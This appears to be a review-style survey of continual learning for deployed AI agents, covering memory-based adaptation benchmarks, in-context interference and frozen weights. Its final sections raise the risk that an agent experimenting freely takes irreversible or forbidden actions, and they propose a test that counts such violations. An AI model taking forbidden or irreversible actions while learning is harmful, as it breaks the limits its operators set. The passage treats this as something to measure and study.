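Standard tests usually divide a dataset so that each class belongs to one task and never comes back. Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2024) object to this division in *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models*. They assign classes to tasks at random, so dogs might appear in the first task and again in the fifth, and ask whether existing methods have benefited from the tidier division. As in the work of Korte and colleagues, their criticism concerns how researchers divide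 the stream, not how far the data are from the pre-training data. Random division can even make remembering easier, because a returning class has the effect of replay without a separate replay step.

### Why a new task may be less new than it looks

Pre-training covers so much that a task can be new in its details but otherwise familiar. An agent new to a company's database has already seen an enormous number of database queries. It knows how to write a query and only has to learn facts such as which column holds the price, which it can look up and write down. This is a much smaller step than going from photographs to doodles, where a frozen image network lacked the features it needed. The argument from private structure is therefore strong for facts but weaker for skills.

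Developers can also retrain their models periodically, either from scratch or by continued pre-training with replay of older data, since training on new data alone can cause forgetting. This works for public changes such as a new version of a programming library, although an agent may have to work without that knowledge for months until the next model is released. It works less well for private facts, because a company that serves one model to all its customers can't simply train it on each customer's confidential data.

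Some deployment environments hardly change. A model that sorts the same parts on one production line, under fixed lights, may meet nothing new for years, and leaving it unchanged is safer than letting it keep learning. How likely a model is to meet unfamiliar tasks therefore depends on its job. The argument that deployed agents will meet such tasks rests on examples, not on a count of how often they do.

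### Learning through context and memory

An agent can adapt after deployment without further training. A language model's answer depends on its weights and its context, the text it receives with each request. In-context learning means that the model uses examples or a record of earlier work in its context to do better on the next problem. Because the context has a maximum length, many agents also keep a memory outside the model, such as a file of notes, and copy the relevant parts into the context when they need them. The software that manages this memory and runs the agent's tools is called a harness.

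*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning through weights and learning through memory with one formula,

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is everything the harness stores, $e$ is the latest experience and $U$ is the rule for updating them. The experiments in earlier sections mostly changed $\theta$. In an agent with frozen weights, $\theta$ stays the same and only $s$ changes.

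*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well agents learn in this way. It has six tasks, each a series of related problems, for a total of 301 problems. The tasks include fixing bugs, forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and working out which radio channels are free.

A task qualifies only if it leaves plenty of room for improvement and requires the agent to learn things that are specific to the task and that it can't recover from general pre-training. Otherwise a strong model could do well without learning anything. The problems must also share some hidden structure, and earlier ones must give useful information about later ones. Two or three experts in the field reviewed whether each task was realistic and whether experience should help.

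In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 trial queries before each answer. The researchers gave the columns obscure names and listed prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other product groups. The reward is $1 - q/15$ for a correct answer after $q$ trial queries and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that has already found the right table may need one query, while an agent starting afresh needs two or three.

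After question 20, a migration changes some of the database's structure. The electronics table gains a column with updated prices but keeps the old one. The migration also renames one table to mark it as obsolete, removes some of that table's rows, and splits a date column into year and month. An agent now has to recognise which of its earlier lessons are out of date.

Some of the six tasks meet the pre-training requirement better than others. The researchers invented the database's structure, but the programming task uses real bug reports from two public code repositories, tablib and tenacity, which the models may well have seen during pre-training.

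### How much the agents gained

To separate learning from initial ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible reward, the normalised gain is

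$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned an average reward of 0.551 on the database task with experience and 0.205 without it. The maximum reward is 1, so the gain of 0.346 was about 44 per cent of the possible 0.795. Even a perfect learner could not reach the maximum, though, because it would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without a single trial query.

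The next table gives the average gain over all six tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The full-context system keeps the entire history of the model's earlier work in context for as long as it fits. The notepad is a set of notes that the model keeps updating. Mem0 extracts separate memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after each problem. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and condenses it as it grows.

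| System | Model | Normalised gain, % | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
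| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems. Full context with Sonnet 4.6 has the highest gain, but the intervals of the leading systems overlap. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad gained slightly more. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which has slightly different averages, Mem0 is ahead of full context with GPT-5.4, at 22.4 per cent compared with 18.9 per cent. A fairer conclusion is that elaborate memory systems don't reliably beat the simplest method, and that ACE costs the most and helps little.

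The best kind of memory also depends on the task. GPT-5.4 gained nearly twice as much with full context as with Mem0 on the radio task, but about one and a half times as much with Mem0 as with full context on the database task. This is possibly because the radio task requires evidence from many scans, including evidence of transmitters that have fallen silent, while the database task mostly requires a few separate facts, which are easy to store and look up.

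### Old conclusions and hasty corrections

Asawa and colleagues report that agents often stick to early, incorrect conclusions, even after feedback that their answers are wrong. The database migration makes this mistake easy. After 20 questions, the agent's context is full of successful queries that use the old price column. That column still exists, so an old query runs without an error and returns a plausible but outdated price. Each trial query lowers the reward for that question by a fifteenth, so constantly checking assumptions wastes queries during the first half of the task, but an agent that never checks will fail in the second half.

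The detailed examples show other failures. In the sales task, an agent's yearly feedback was a single overall score. After a score of 0.945, the agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it forecast almost no change for the next five years. Its score then fell to 0.936. The next year, the agent decided that it had predicted too few sales and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year for the same beds. It revised its view too readily, based on a score that wasn't specific to beds.

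In another task, an agent estimates how long groups of patients survive, using a series of medical studies that each measure different things. By the fifteenth study, one agent had already seen data on family history and cognitive tests. The new study lacked these variables, so the agent needed the earlier data to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups. Instead, it concluded that those groups came from a different set of studies and gave all 28 the same estimates. Its reward was 0.005, barely more than it would have received for reporting the average for everyone.

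Experience can also make an agent much worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it used a notepad. Asawa and colleagues found that stored lessons can be false generalisations or out of date, though they don't identify the cause of the smaller winnings here.

The normalised gain can be split into a part from the first problem after each change in a task and a part from the problems that follow. Gain on the first problem must come from earlier experience, because the agent has had no feedback on the new version yet. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on these first problems, so nearly all of their gain came after feedback on the new version. However, the calculation weights each part by its share of the problems. The poker task has 120 hands but only five stages, so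 the first part would be small even for an agent that carries its lessons over perfectly.

### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, so evidence about newer models comes from other tests. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on sequences of small machine-learning research problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits noisy data. The agents usually had 30 minutes per problem. Like Asawa and colleagues' study, it compared agents that started afresh on each problem with agents that kept their conversations and files.

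They measured both how soon each agent found a good solution and how good its final solution was. Their efficiency score averages the quality of the best solution so far over the whole time limit. Suppose two agents have 30 minutes, and both find a solution worth 0.8, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. Their scores are 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40, which are 24 points apart on a 100-point scale even though the final solutions are equally good.

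Keeping experience raised the average efficiency score for all five agents:

| Agent's model | Efficiency gain, points |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 |

The smaller gains are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, its efficiency gains varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain.

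The benefit also shrank as the agents worked. Averaged over the five, agents with experience were 24.0 points ahead after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol produced slightly worse final solutions on average with experience than without it. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues gave agents useful notes from related tasks and compared them with agents that received mismatched notes or none. The relevant notes changed how the agents began and searched, but did not consistently improve their final results. With more time, agents can apparently rediscover much of what they would have learned from earlier experience.

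*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 ordinary professional tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. These figures look lower than the agent's success rate on the levels it reached because failing one level rules out the later ones. An agent with an independent 75 per cent chance of passing each level it attempted would, on average, complete 46 per cent of all levels and finish 24 per cent of tasks.

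When the 17 systems received feedback on a failed submission and could revise it once, their level completion rates rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain came from correcting work on the current level, so it does not measure how much experience from earlier tasks helped.

Some agents have shown almost no improvement with practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, agents repeatedly played part of a complex card game after receiving the rulebook, the list of cards and a map. Epoch AI told them that only their last games would count and encouraged them to take notes. Over 30 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not get better, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Epoch AI has since tested newer models but no longer publishes charts of learning across games, so it is unclear from the newer models' scores whether they improve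 with practice.

Other tests are more encouraging. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours, and their average performance followed a smooth curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the elapsed time, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is when it reaches half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are $S_{\max} = 0.55$, $t_{\text{mid}} = 0.8$ hours and $\beta = 0.93$, which give a score of about 30 per cent after one hour and 51 per cent after twelve. These gains come from working longer on each task, so they don't show that what an agent learned on one task helps with the next.

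*SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models. Every form of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

### When earlier tasks are useful to later ones

These results are easier to reconcile if the benefit of experience depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of task sequence, covering coding, research questions and language problems. In the controlled sequences, later tasks are designed to reuse partial solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones, while the naive sequences don't guarantee that earlier work will be useful.

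The controlled sequences clearly showed which memory designs helped agents learn, but the naive ones hardly distinguished between them. On naive sequences and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse. The researchers' own design, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experiences, then saves records of past work, general insights and reusable skills.

A strong result on a controlled sequence therefore shows that an agent can reuse a relevant lesson, but not that it will ignore irrelevant ones. Ignoring them matters more in an unfamiliar environment, where neither the agent nor its developer knows in advance which earlier lessons still apply.

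Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, measured this interference more directly. Their agent repaired computer code over 12 rounds in which several families of problem kept returning. It tested each proposed instruction before storing it, but an instruction that helped with one family could still hurt performance on another. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the current problem's family, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the stored instructions were the same. This works if the agent can tell which family a problem belongs to, but an unfamiliar problem may not belong to any of them.

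### What frozen weights protect

Learning through context protects everything stored in the weights. If an agent's memory turns out to be harmful, someone can clear it and recover the original model exactly. A written note is also easier to inspect and delete than a change spread over billions of weights. Learning through context also preserves safety training, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken. However, a bad note could still lead the agent to act unsafely while the note is in use.

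None of this protects what the agent learned after deployment, which exists only in its context and memory. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed how tasks interfere with one another within a context. They studied a simplified model with one layer of attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its context. In each task $t$, the model must predict $y = w_t^\top x$ from examples, where the weights $w_t$ are fixed within a task but differ between tasks. The examples for all the tasks follow one another in a single context.

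The model's attention can't separate the tasks, so it combines their examples. In the simplest case, with inputs of equal variance and many examples of each task, its prediction for task $t$ is close to

$$\hat y = x^\top\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s\right),$$

and the average squared error is

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s - w_t \right\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the first task has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). On the second task, the model uses the average, (0.5, 0.5), and its error is 0.5. With only the second task's examples, the error would be close to zero. Adding more examples of both tasks doesn't help, because the average stays the same. If the two tasks had identical weights, the earlier examples would reduce random error.

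A plain average would also be slow to reflect a change. After 20 lessons that support an old value and five that support a new one, the old value would still have four-fifths of the weight. Agents have a similar difficulty after a database migration, but the comparison is only suggestive because a real language model has many layers and can give more attention to recent or relevant text.

Li and colleagues measure forgetting as the squared difference between the model's prediction just after a task and its prediction at the end of the sequence, so an improvement counts as forgetting too. If a third task in the example also has weights (0, 1), the average becomes (0.33, 0.67). This is closer to the second task's true weights, so the error on that task falls from 0.5 to 0.22, but the change in prediction still counts as forgetting. Their claim that similar later tasks increase forgetting is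 therefore true of their measure, but it doesn't mean that performance gets worse.

Li and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this time measuring accuracy directly. The context contained examples of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, followed by the same number of examples of sorting news stories into four topics. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each task on its own and in the combined context.

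| Examples per task | News, alone | News, after reviews | Reviews, alone | Reviews, after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 94.8 | 49.6 |
| 19 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 92.2 | 53.6 |

The review examples made the model worse at news when there were few examples of each, but this effect disappeared with 19 of each. Accuracy on the earlier task, the reviews, fell much further, and most of that drop remained. It fell to about 50%, the same as random guessing between two answers. The model can't have lost the ability to judge a review, because its weights hadn't changed. Perhaps it often answered with a news topic, or the newer examples made it unclear which task to do.

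A clearer instruction, or removing the news examples, might restore the accuracy immediately. This is the main practical difference from forgetting in the weights, where recovering an old skill usually takes further training. The model was also very small, and a larger one might handle the change of task more easily. But a deployed agent has to decide for itself which parts of a long history to keep in context, and the results on *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that even much stronger models do this unreliably.

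Frozen weights also limit what an agent can learn. Narayanan and colleagues built a classifier with frozen weights that learns new classes and conditions only by storing labelled examples, and they report competitive accuracy with minimal forgetting. Before freezing the network, they trained it on data described with the same concepts as the later tasks, such as the strokes that make up both letters and digits. The classifier can therefore learn a new class as a new combination of known concepts, but storing examples can't teach the frozen network to extract new features.

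### Rapid progress in novel environments

Agents have recently become much better at working out a single new environment. Asawa and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, as a measure of how well a system acquires skills within an environment. When the foundation introduced the benchmark in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

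In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up. The best models can therefore learn a great deal in environments built to be new to them. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the surrounding software can matter almost as much as the model.

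This progress shows that models can handle some tasks outside their pre-training data, and it may mean that the newest models would do much better on *Continual Learning Bench* than the 12 systems tested so far. But an agent could score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 even if it erased its memory after each environment. In a long deployment, an agent starts its fortieth project with notes from the previous 39, some of them wrong or out of date, and it may have to return to the first project and still do it properly.

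Exploring can also be riskier after deployment. In a test environment, an agent can try an action to see what happens, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. An agent could become very good at figuring out new environments by experimenting freely, but that habit would make it more dangerous where some actions are irreversible.

A test of safe learning across a long stream would have to measure all of this in one run. Testers could run an agent through dozens of environments without clearing its memory, change some of the rules along the way, and bring back early environments near the end. They would forbid some actions throughout and count every violation, including those the agent commits while still learning how an environment works. A second run, with the same agent's memory cleared before each environment, would show whether experience had made it more capable, more dangerous or both.
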